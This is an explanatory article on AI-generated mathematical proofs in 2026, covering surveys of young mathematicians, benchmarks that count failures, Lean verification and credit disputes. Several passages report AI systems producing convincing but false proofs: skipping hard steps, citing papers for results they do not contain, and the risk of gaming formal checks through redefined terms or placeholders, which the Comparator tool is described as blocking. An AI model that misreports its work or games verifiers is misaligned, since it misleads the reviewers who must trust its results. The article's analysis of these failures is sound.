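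Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who received a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, expected people to supply theories and ideas while AI handled the technical details. As AI improved, he thought, mathematicians would "redefine what are technical details", and their joy would not change. This has happened before, as computers have already taken over calculations that once counted as research. But his argument assumes that something interesting will always remain for people to do, which the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November made harder to take for granted.

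Tao's argument survived best because he had assumed strong AI from the start. In July he had warned that AI might prove a major result that nobody could explain, and the enormous first version of the Riemann proof came very close to that. According to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a readable guide within days. The proof's early arrival surprised even Tao, who had estimated a month earlier that people and AI would together prove the hypothesis around 2050. He assumes that acceptance by other mathematicians is a human process that authors and their tools cannot speed up by themselves. That was still true in December, but it guarantees only that there is work for people to do, and someone would have to pay for it.

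### The fear for students in October

The October release turned attention to people who had just entered the field. The New York Times reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that experts expected the upheaval to affect students most, especially graduate students about to join the profession. In the collection of reactions published by Proofs and Prompts, Henry Bradford said he worried most about the next generation. It takes years to become good enough to contribute, and he feared that bright young people might no longer have a reason to put in that time. He wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for young researchers to become established.

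Nicholas Williams was sad for people who like to solve problems. Roman Sauer warned mathematicians against retreating to whatever abilities still seemed human, because that would force them into a smaller and smaller role. He wanted them to expand their idea of what a mathematician does. Proofs and Prompts printed the reactions without affiliations or career stages, so it is unclear how many contributors were students.

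Later that month, the site ran a series for people considering a PhD or looking for a postdoc. In *Letter to a worried student*, David Madore (2026), an associate professor at Télécom Paris, reprinted his email to a student who was thinking of a different career. He told the student that the mathematical community, including himself, was "extremely concerned". He could not promise how things would turn out, but he thought understanding would remain a human activity, because solved problems serve no purpose unless people understand them.

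So far, most of the people speaking about students had secure jobs. Three MIT graduate students, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, surveyed students and postdocs directly. They had planned a small questionnaire for a letter to their department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous replies between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs, according to the Chinese demography blog 严肃的人口学八卦 (2026), in *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群*.

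| Subject of the question | Pessimistic answer | Optimistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a few months earlier | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 76.5% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |
| AI solving a problem they are working on | 86 people would be "very unhappy" | 6 people would be "very happy" |

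Romero (2026), who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, argues in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that these answers are what a dying field looks like. He concedes that they describe how people saw their odds, not what they will do. The question about staying in academia also recorded only the direction of the change, so a student whose estimate fell from 80% to 75% counts the same as one whose estimate fell to zero. The 69.9% figure is close to the roughly 70% of PhD graduates who leave academia anyway, but the two measure different things, and neither shows how many people AI will drive out.

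Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that participation was voluntary and the sample not scientifically representative. People upset about AI had more reason to answer a questionnaire about the trouble it was causing. But the survey closed two days after the October release and about six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have darkened since. Among respondents, 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, but only 8% had already decided to do so.

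The respondents' comments match the fears that their seniors had voiced for them. Many worried about a lack of starter problems. Some had asked an adviser for help and been told to ask AI, and others had received requests from several professors to check AI-generated proofs. One respondent thought university managers would easily choose $2,000 of AI computing for a professor over a postdoc at $40,000 a year. About 17% were paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro themselves, often because they feared falling behind.

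Mathematicians were also becoming more secretive. In one account, a research group showed a visitor a problem it had worked on for months, and everyone agreed not to use AI on it. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Several respondents had stopped discussing unfinished work or listing future research directions in their papers. Students who cannot discuss their problems freely lose another part of their training.

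Survey respondents were most negative about the role Tao proposed. More than half would rather leave mathematics than do nothing but digest and explain AI's proofs, 凤凰网 reports. Some doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of young people to do this, and expected AI to take over that work too. The respondents' most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. Those reasons seem to favour Litt's library, although many respondents gain understanding by working things out themselves. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never climbed through the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there.

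More than half also thought their departments had responded poorly. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that universities judge candidates less by their papers and more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, which would show whether a person understands the work. On 13 November the German Mathematical Society called for better conditions for young researchers, who face the most pressure from evaluation. Funding for them has come more slowly. In October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic for workshops, standards and checking AI-assisted results. Commenters on Tao's blog objected that the whole sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of it would go to checking AI's results and to learning tools.

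## Can the results be trusted, and who will check them?

The unit distance disproof is safe to trust, because specialists rebuilt the argument and Lean has checked versions of it. It is much harder to find out how often AI fails, since companies mostly announce successes. In 2026, tests that also counted failures found success rates ranging from about 3% on important open problems to seven out of ten on problems that mathematicians had already solved in private. Computers can now do much of the checking, but people still have to understand a proof and make sure it answers the right question.

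### What one success leaves out

In *About FrontierMath* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI calls results like the one in May an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One success is enough to show this, but judging how much to expect from the next attempt also requires knowing about the failed ones.

Melanie Matchett Wood raised this objection on the day of the announcement, in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. She writes that people cannot learn from the result how often AI has produced a supposed proof that turned out to be false. Many mathematicians have encountered such false proofs when using AI, but people who only read the announcements have not.

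An AI system can fail by giving up on a problem or by returning a false proof, and false proofs give mathematicians more to check. Suppose a system tries 1,000 problems and proves 20 theorems correctly. If it gives up on the other 980, mathematicians have 20 proofs to read, all correct. If it also returns 180 confident but false proofs, they have 200 to read, and nine in ten are wrong. A company that announced only the best result could publish the same press release in both cases.

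Unreported failures matter more for AI than for people because AI companies can attempt so many problems. Daniel Litt points out in the companion paper that a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of them.

OpenAI did supply one of the missing numbers, the success rate. Sébastien Bubeck told Hulick for the June Science News report that repeated runs on the unit distance problem succeeded half the time. The May result was therefore not a fluke. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 75% in two runs and 97% in five.

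But OpenAI measured this rate on a problem that it already knew its model could solve. If a model could solve 10 problems out of 1,000, each of them half the time, its success rate would be 50% on any of those 10 but only 1 in 200 on problems picked at random from the 1,000. Bubeck's figure therefore can't be used to predict results on other problems. That would require testing the model on problems chosen before anyone knows which ones it can solve.

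### The "solved" problems of 2025

Mathematicians also had a particular reason to be careful with OpenAI's claims about Erdős problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. He said "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

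Finding forgotten papers is useful, and Bloom could update his site, but it is a different achievement from solving a problem that has defeated everyone else. Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because the proofs could be correct and still be old. Finding it took someone who knew the website and the literature. For the unit distance proof, Bloom was involved before the announcement, and the companion paper describes the closest earlier work.

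Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from a model reproducing a published solution to a model combining known techniques in a way that counts as real research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a particular proof falls on this range.

In his essay for the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao lists several weaknesses in the public evidence, including overlap with earlier literature. Companies announce successes and leave out failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much human help they had. He adds that people sometimes confuse whether AI can do something with whether they want it to.

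OpenAI was fairly open about human help with the May result, publishing the prompt and the model's first answer. It was less open about failures and costs. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) complained that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

### Tests that count the failures

In a 2026 study, researchers tried an AI system called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 statements of open Erdős problems. These were all the Erdős statements that contributors had by then written for Formal Conjectures, a library of conjectures in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. The system proved or disproved nine (2.5%).

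The nine statements came from only seven problems, because Formal Conjectures splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The people who chose the 353 statements for formalisation were not trying to select the most interesting or difficult ones, so the 2.5% rate covers a mixture of famous questions, neglected ones and parts of problems.

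The same study tried a much simpler method, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again. According to *Eureka* (2026), a report on a public service for producing Lean proofs, this loop repeated all nine of the system's successes, though it cost more on the hardest problems. This suggests that much of the system's success came from combining a good model with a reliable checker.

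The First Proof project instead uses problems that have been solved but whose solutions are unpublished, so every problem has an answer that no AI system can have read. The first round, in February 2026, was informal. The Harvard Mathematics Department says that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work humans had done.

The organisers ran the second round themselves, giving ten problems to four AI systems between 28 May and 1 June (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had 24 hours and received no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models many times and combine the results. Academic teams built them, one from Zurich and Aarhus, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and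 one from Princeton.

About 30 experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. Together, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems, and the best one alone got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. On one problem, about random equations, a system found a correct approach that the problem's human solvers had not used. On another, about stretching four-dimensional boxes, no system made substantial progress.

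A pass meant that the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad writing or citations, so a solution could pass without being ready for publication.

The First Proof problems all had human proofs of at most eight pages, so the results don't show that AI can solve 70% of research problems. One proof took only a few hours to find, while another took four to five months. The selection also made the test harder in one respect, because the organisers first tried the candidate problems on several weaker models and kept ten that none of those models solved. They planned a third round for August to October.

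The third test, FrontierMath Erdős, uses important problems that nobody had solved. In August, Bloom went through the 652 open problems on his website and picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The resulting test contains 68 conjectures, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt, with 72 hours, $300 of computing and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access.

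Adamczewski and Bloom published the first results in September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. The two successes cost $218 and $247. Counting the failures, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

They also had to correct an accounting error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Each attempt that ran to the limit had therefore cost more than $500. They recalculated every cost and removed a third solution, which had cost $405. Readers could not have noticed such an error in an announcement that listed only the solved problems.

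Two successes in 68 conjectures are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra many more times, with larger budgets and different settings. These extra runs don't count towards the score, but they show how much the outcome depends on the problem.

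| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

On problem 1, Astra succeeded half the time, the same rate Bubeck gave for the unit distance problem. Over the whole table it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%, and all 14 successes came from five problems. Someone who heard only about problem 1 would greatly overestimate the model's chances elsewhere. But the successes on problems 548 and 571 show that a single failed attempt doesn't mean a model can't solve a problem. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

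The score may also underestimate AI's mathematical ability, because a model has to find a proof and then write it in Lean within the same budget. According to Epoch AI, the unit distance disproof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from an advanced theorem that the paper could cite but the Lean version had to prove from scratch. A model could rediscover the May result and still score zero if it ran out of money before finishing the Lean version.

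The 3% score soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed a quarter of the problems (17 of 68) as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty less than three months earlier. The 17 solved problems aren't directly comparable with the 3% score, because they include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts.

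### Why it takes so long to check a proof

Wood also warns that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared for this. Tao gives a reason to expect convincing false proofs. He writes that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory answer, which makes it unusually good at finding cases where an answer looks right but is not.

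Mathematicians have always received false proofs. Tao mentions the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that arrives at every public email address. Experts could often dismiss these quickly because the writing was strange or misused basic terms. AI writes with almost perfect spelling, grammar and formatting, so those clues are no longer much help.

The First Proof referees found that AI solutions tended to give routine steps in careful detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some relied on "standard arguments" for a key step without giving any. Others cited papers for results that those papers did not contain. One solution to a probability problem cited the literature for two essential steps. The referees could not find either step in the cited papers, and they constructed a counterexample to one. Another system tried to prove that the answer to a question was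 no, when it was yes.

Errors in routine steps are usually easy to repair, but an error in a skipped step can invalidate the proof, so a referee has to reconstruct the steps the text leaves out. Martin Hairer made a similar complaint about AI's writing in June.

Tao sees a problem even with correct and well-written AI proofs. People who write proofs often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can use these signs to decide where to slow down. AI can remove them, so the easy and difficult steps look equally simple. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers.

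First Proof also gives an idea of how much work it takes to check proofs compared with writing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions in about six hours for $117. The UCLA harness cost $4,799, the most of the four. To grade the 39 solutions, each limited to 12 pages, the organisers brought their referees to Harvard for two days. If all 30 referees worked the whole time, they spent 60 days in total, or about a day and a half per solution. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences that the difficulty of checking the solutions was one of the main findings.

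Those referees had agreed to come, and Abouzaid and colleagues gave them modest research funding, but most checking depends on volunteers. Bloom says people send his website submissions hundreds of pages long that the senders themselves cannot read. According to Tao, the site already held dozens of AI-generated proofs in August. Many were probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert volunteer to check them, and several senders had said they weren't qualified to do it.

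Before AI, writing a long proof took more work than reading one, so authors had a reason to be selective. Now someone can spend an afternoon prompting a model and produce a proof that takes a stranger weeks to check. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to reduce this burden by disclosing their tools, giving precise references and supplying formal proofs where feasible, but this can help only if they know enough to do it.

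The unit distance proof was unusually easy to check, partly because it was so short, as Victor Wang pointed out. Readers needed only a first or second semester of graduate algebraic number theory to follow it. The proof also solved a famous problem, and OpenAI had asked suitable experts to look at it. An unknown person with a 300-page proof of a minor conjecture can expect much less attention, even if the proof is right.

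### What Lean settles

Lean can take over much of this work. Its kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Checking also takes much less time than searching. In the *Eureka* service, the AI model's writing takes 86% of the running time and Lean's checking takes 9%.

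A submission could still be designed to get around the kernel, so FrontierMath Erdős uses a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the conjecture and requires the submission to prove exactly the same statement. It also compares the definitions, since redefining "distance", for example, could make a hard conjecture trivial. It rejects any proof that assumes more than Lean's standard axioms or uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Then it runs the whole proof through the kernel again, without relying on anything the AI system did earlier. Epoch AI expects Lean to contain some bugs, but thinks they will very rarely let a false proof through.

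AI has recently become much better at translating ordinary proofs into Lean. In May, Meta released what it described as a formalisation of 26 mathematics textbooks, which was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In early September, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines, and experts concluded that the work was sound. By 9 November, the same task took 30 hours.

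Formal verification can resolve doubts that human reviewers have left open for years. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A Lean version confirmed it in November 2026. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but human authors and referees had missed them. AI proofs should therefore be compared with a published literature that also contains mistakes.

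OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for fewer than half of the papers in its October release, and soon had to withdraw or repair several papers. As formalisation gets easier, mathematicians could reasonably refuse to read a long AI proof until its sender provides a Lean version. That would spare them from reading many false proofs, though it would be unfair to people working in fields whose basic definitions are still missing from Lean's library.

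A correct Lean proof establishes only the statement that someone typed in. This limit mattered when AlphaProof Nexus worked on Erdős problem 741, which involves the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets, this share keeps rising and falling as one counts further and never settles. Such a set has no exact density, but it has an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest levels that the share keeps returning to. Mathematicians therefore have to choose which density the problem refers to, and Lean can't check whether their choice matches what Erdős meant. The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and Lean could confirm both results. The version with lower density remains open.

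A person has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This is much less work than checking a proof, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof may take a million. But it requires someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI still looked for more experts because its own staff were not Lean specialists.

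Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show that anyone understands it. Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 passed every check before people had studied it properly. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of 2, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is big enough.

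The proof used a sequence of matrices (grids of numbers). While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" any of Astra's five solutions, and call their own summaries placeholders until experts write full papers. They are certain the proofs are correct, but can't yet say how much is new, because it may take experts a long time to distinguish an important idea from a clever rearrangement of old ones.

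For such cases, Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with proper credit to earlier work. He says a proof that nobody can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

This rule is about what mathematicians should publish, and it doesn't make an unexplained theorem any less true. An engineer who needs only the result could rely on a Lean proof that nobody understands, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere would need to understand it. The rule would also save reviewers' time, because whoever submits a proof would have to understand it first.

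### A conference tries new rules

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have adopted a test similar to Tao's. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

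Each rule puts some of the burden back on authors. The limit makes them choose their best work. Because names are public, anyone who submits a careless paper risks embarrassment even if the committee rejects it. The video is the most direct test of understanding, though a weak one, since an author can rehearse a script written by AI. Live questions would be harder to prepare for but would take more of the reviewers' time.

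The rules have not kept submissions down. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and in November the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. A limit of five papers per author affects only the most prolific, so the total can still double if many people send one or two more papers than before. The list doesn't show how many of the extra papers exist because of AI, or how many are wrong, but the committee still has to review them. With three reviews per paper, it would need about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400, and watching a ten-minute video for each paper would take nearly 280 hours.

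Tao can imagine journals using AI to filter out papers with inadequate verification, missing credit or incoherent explanations, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. But he doesn't believe AI can replace human referees, because other mathematicians still have to decide whether a result is worth learning and building on.

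## Who deserves the credit for a proof that a model finds?

In his chip.pl article, Kowal asked who the author of a discovery is if a machine produces the proof and scientists only verify it. People did more than verify the unit distance disproof, and there are four candidates for a share of the credit:

- OpenAI's model found the argument.
- OpenAI's staff built the model and chose the problems. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its answer.
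- The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper made the argument shorter, more general and easier to follow.
- Evgeny Golod, Igor Shafarevich and later number theorists supplied the theorems and ideas it depends on.

A mathematics paper's author normally has the idea, writes the text and takes responsibility for any mistakes, but in this case no single candidate for credit did all three.

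### How papers have credited the result

OpenAI credits a model in the headline of its announcement, but its paper lists only "OpenAI" as author. In the paper's statement on the use of AI, OpenAI says that staff and outside mathematicians examined the proof, but doesn't name them. Alon and colleagues write that the theorem is "due to an internal model at OpenAI" and claim only a digested, simplified and somewhat generalised version. They credit Will Sawin for suggesting a single prime and thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference. In his own paper, Sawin credits "a team at OpenAI". A week later, Senger wrote that "artificial intelligence" had disproved the conjecture.

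In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch pointed out that OpenAI's paper had no human authors, and he added in the comments that perhaps Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should have been listed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the whole company had achieved the result and that "singling out humans at the end of the funnel is simply inappropriate", and Gasarch deferred to him.

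Bubeck has a point, since building the model surely took far more work than running it on one problem. But an author's name also tells readers whom to ask about a proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected mathematicians to need time to digest Levent Alpöge's enormous Lean proof. He was glad, though, that "at least we have a human author to communicate with". Particle physicists have long dealt with the difficulty Bubeck raises by listing hundreds or thousands of authors on a paper.

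The nine mathematicians' share of the credit is easier to settle. Thomas Bloom writes that the model's original proof was completely valid and that people then significantly improved it. The nine published those improvements under their own names and credited the model with the discovery.

### What a missing citation means

Melanie Matchett Wood's complaint in the companion paper is about credit for the people who did earlier work. Mathematicians have to cite papers whose ideas influenced them, so if someone leaves out a closely related paper, colleagues assume that the person didn't know it and had the idea independently. Wood argues that nobody can assume this about ChatGPT, which is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

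It would also be unsafe to assume that a model drew on a paper for a particular answer just because it processed that paper in training. A missing citation is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model found a result independently, though it would suggest independent discovery in a person's work.

Wood expects the problem to become more common, because people will write many papers containing ideas that AI suggested. For example, a student might publish a clever trick from a chatbot without knowing that it comes from someone else's paper, because the chatbot didn't cite the paper. Wood wants mathematicians to agree on a rule for such cases, but she doesn't propose one.

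Wood's complaint fits some of the earlier work better than the rest. The model's original answer names several classical theorems, including those of Golod and Shafarevich, but cites no papers. OpenAI added references afterwards, and its published version cites Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna and describes the construction of the number fields as a special case of Hajir and Maire's method. Wood may have been judging an earlier draft.

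However, the published version doesn't cite Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who in a 2007 paper applied the pigeonhole principle to products of prime ideals in much the same way as the model did. Alon and colleagues credit Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan with the idea as well. OpenAI's bibliography also omits work by Hendrik Lenstra and by Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman, who had used infinite towers of number fields to construct codes and sphere packings.

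These omissions do not prove that the model took the ideas from those papers. According to Alon and colleagues, many details differ. Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number from the pigeonhole step, and the exact size of its denominator mattered. The unit distance proof needs a great many numbers, and the size of the denominator doesn't affect whether the conjecture is false. The nine authors therefore write only that the ideas "may, at least in retrospect, be attributed" to earlier mathematicians. The pigeonhole principle is also so common that a person could easily have thought to use it without reading the 2007 paper.

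Citations record what influenced an author, but they also lead readers to earlier work and reward the people who did it. It may be impossible to find out what influenced a model, but specialists can still look for the closest earlier work, as the nine authors did.

### Did mathematicians agree to this?

Victor Wang asks about the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies. He thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He asks whether they had in mind that an AI might use their papers to produce headline results, possibly with large financial consequences. He also asks whether all mathematicians who post their papers online for free want AI to have free access to them too.

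Mathematicians routinely build on one another's theorems without asking or paying. The nine authors themselves adapted a theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna to improve the proof. Companies have also long sold encryption based on number theory without paying number theorists. If anyone may use a theorem as long as they give credit, OpenAI met that condition by citing the three men. It also published the proof, which Sawin and others improved without needing the company's permission.

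But an AI company's use of mathematicians' work differs in two ways. Mathematicians who use each other's theorems belong to a community in which each can later learn from the other, whereas OpenAI shared the proof but kept the model that found it. An AI company also uses papers to build a product that may compete with their authors, while an encryption company that applies a theorem does not try to prove new ones before number theorists can.

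Hajir and Maire's paper dates from 2001, and their later one with Ramakrishna from 2021. They could hardly have agreed to a use that few people expected, so posting their work is weak evidence of consent. The custom of building freely on published theorems justifies OpenAI's use of the result, but it doesn't show that authors agreed to let companies train models on their papers. Wang leaves that question open.

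### The Navier–Stokes result

A much angrier dispute concerns the proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved two of the four versions of the official prize problem, C and D, which ask for an example of a flow that breaks down and allow a smooth outside force. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth.

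The hard part is to find a flow that blows up while the outside force stays smooth. The force makes the problem sound easier than it is, because one can choose any flow, including one that blows up, and call whatever is left over in the equations the force. But when the flow blows up, that force usually becomes infinite too.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a vortex that gets narrower and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks roughly like τ^(1/2) and its speed grows roughly like τ^(−1/2). When τ falls from 1 to a millionth, the core becomes about 1,000 times narrower and 1,000 times faster. It also contains so much less fluid that its energy falls by a factor of very roughly 1,000. At the core's edge, the flow would need an infinite outside force, so the agents added small, rapidly oscillating pulses that cancel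 the infinite part.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method of using an outside force in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Diego Córdoba supervised. By 2023 the two had shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up under a force that isn't smooth. On Mastodon, Tao (2026) explained that they repeatedly add small, high-frequency corrections to a flow, and the existing flow amplifies each correction until the correction dominates. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

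Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this programme in a private collaboration, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force and checked the proof in Lean. They released the result just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

### What the two sides say

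Buckmaster published a statement with the results. Bubeck replied on X the next day, and TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares the two accounts.

| Subject | Buckmaster | OpenAI and Bubeck | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI began | It had heard about the pair's progress | It had heard rumours on 1 September of two solved Millennium problems | OpenAI admits that the rumours prompted it, and later connected them with the pair |
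| The version with a force | Almost nobody else was working on it | Separate groups of agents received all the versions | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their approach |
| Codex drafts | The pair put all their drafts into Codex | Nobody accessed specific user data | Only OpenAI's own statements |
| Human help | A whole team worked on the problem | "Very little human input" | OpenAI describes staff guiding the agents |
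| Authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work | No independent record of the calls |

OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The similarity between the two projects therefore doesn't show that OpenAI saw private drafts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Euler problem by completely different means, but that their Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

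OpenAI changed its answer about user data. On 8 September it wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next evening OpenAI told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That period began about 9 July, so it includes the pair's August breakthrough but leaves out much of their earlier work, which had gone on for most of a year.

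Awan (2026) concludes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that there is no basis for saying OpenAI trained on the unpublished proof. That is a fair reading of the evidence so far, and Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone. But all the evidence that OpenAI did not train on the proof comes from OpenAI. TNW lists facts that could settle the matter, including which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI was allowed to train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain.

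OpenAI's own account largely supports Buckmaster on human help. Staff first set nearly 100 agents to work on the Euler equations. After they succeeded, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to combine the best ideas from separate groups. About 10,000 agents worked in the group that found the proof. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they may have organised the search without contributing mathematical ideas. They still did much more than in May, when the model answered a single prompt, yet both papers list only "OpenAI" as author. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that this hides who contributed the strategy, the intermediate steps and the final proof.

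Buckmaster and Bubeck may be talking about authorship of different papers. Buckmaster says OpenAI made two offers. Under one, he and Levent Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its own result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and crediting OpenAI's model. Bubeck says he remarked that things "would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" because he didn't think a rival's employee should be an author of OpenAI's work. If he meant only the Navier–Stokes paper, he could have wanted Alpöge left off it without trying to take away credit for the Euler result. Alpöge was not on the calls, and nobody independent heard them.

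Buckmaster declined both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result that way. He says Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck apologised for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words" and says he took the remark back immediately.

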